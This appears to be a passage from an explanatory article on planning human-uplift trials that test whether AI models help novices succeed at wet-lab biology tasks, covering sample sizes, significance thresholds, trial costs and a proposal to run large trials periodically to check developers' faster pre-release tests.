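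The last two rows are both for a five-point improvement, but the assistant works only with a model, so the study doesn't need two groups without a model. Researchers need far fewer participants when they study changes of this kind, and fewer still if the change has a big effect. If expert-quality questions raised novices' success from 20% to 32%, as in the earlier example, about 410 people would be enough. The stricter 0.005 standard would increase all of these numbers by about 70%.

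The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, or about $12,400 each. At that rate, a trial with 2,750 participants would cost about $34 million, though the real figure would be lower because most of the costs were fixed, according to Righetti. He considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. A team of four spent more than a year on this one, and he expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

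He proposes running large trials about twice a year alongside the quick tests developers run on each new model. The trials would show how far those tests can be trusted, and adding another model to a trial would cost little once participants had been recruited. This approach only works if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model. OpenAI's framework also calls for periodic deeper studies to check its faster tests.

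Researchers could sensibly start by replaying the existing questions, since that needs no new participants. If adding facts improved the answers much more than changing the style did, the next trial could skip the group whose questions were only restyled and put more people in the others. If neither change helped much on a current model, the researchers could instead spend the money on studying practical skill or people who already know some biology.
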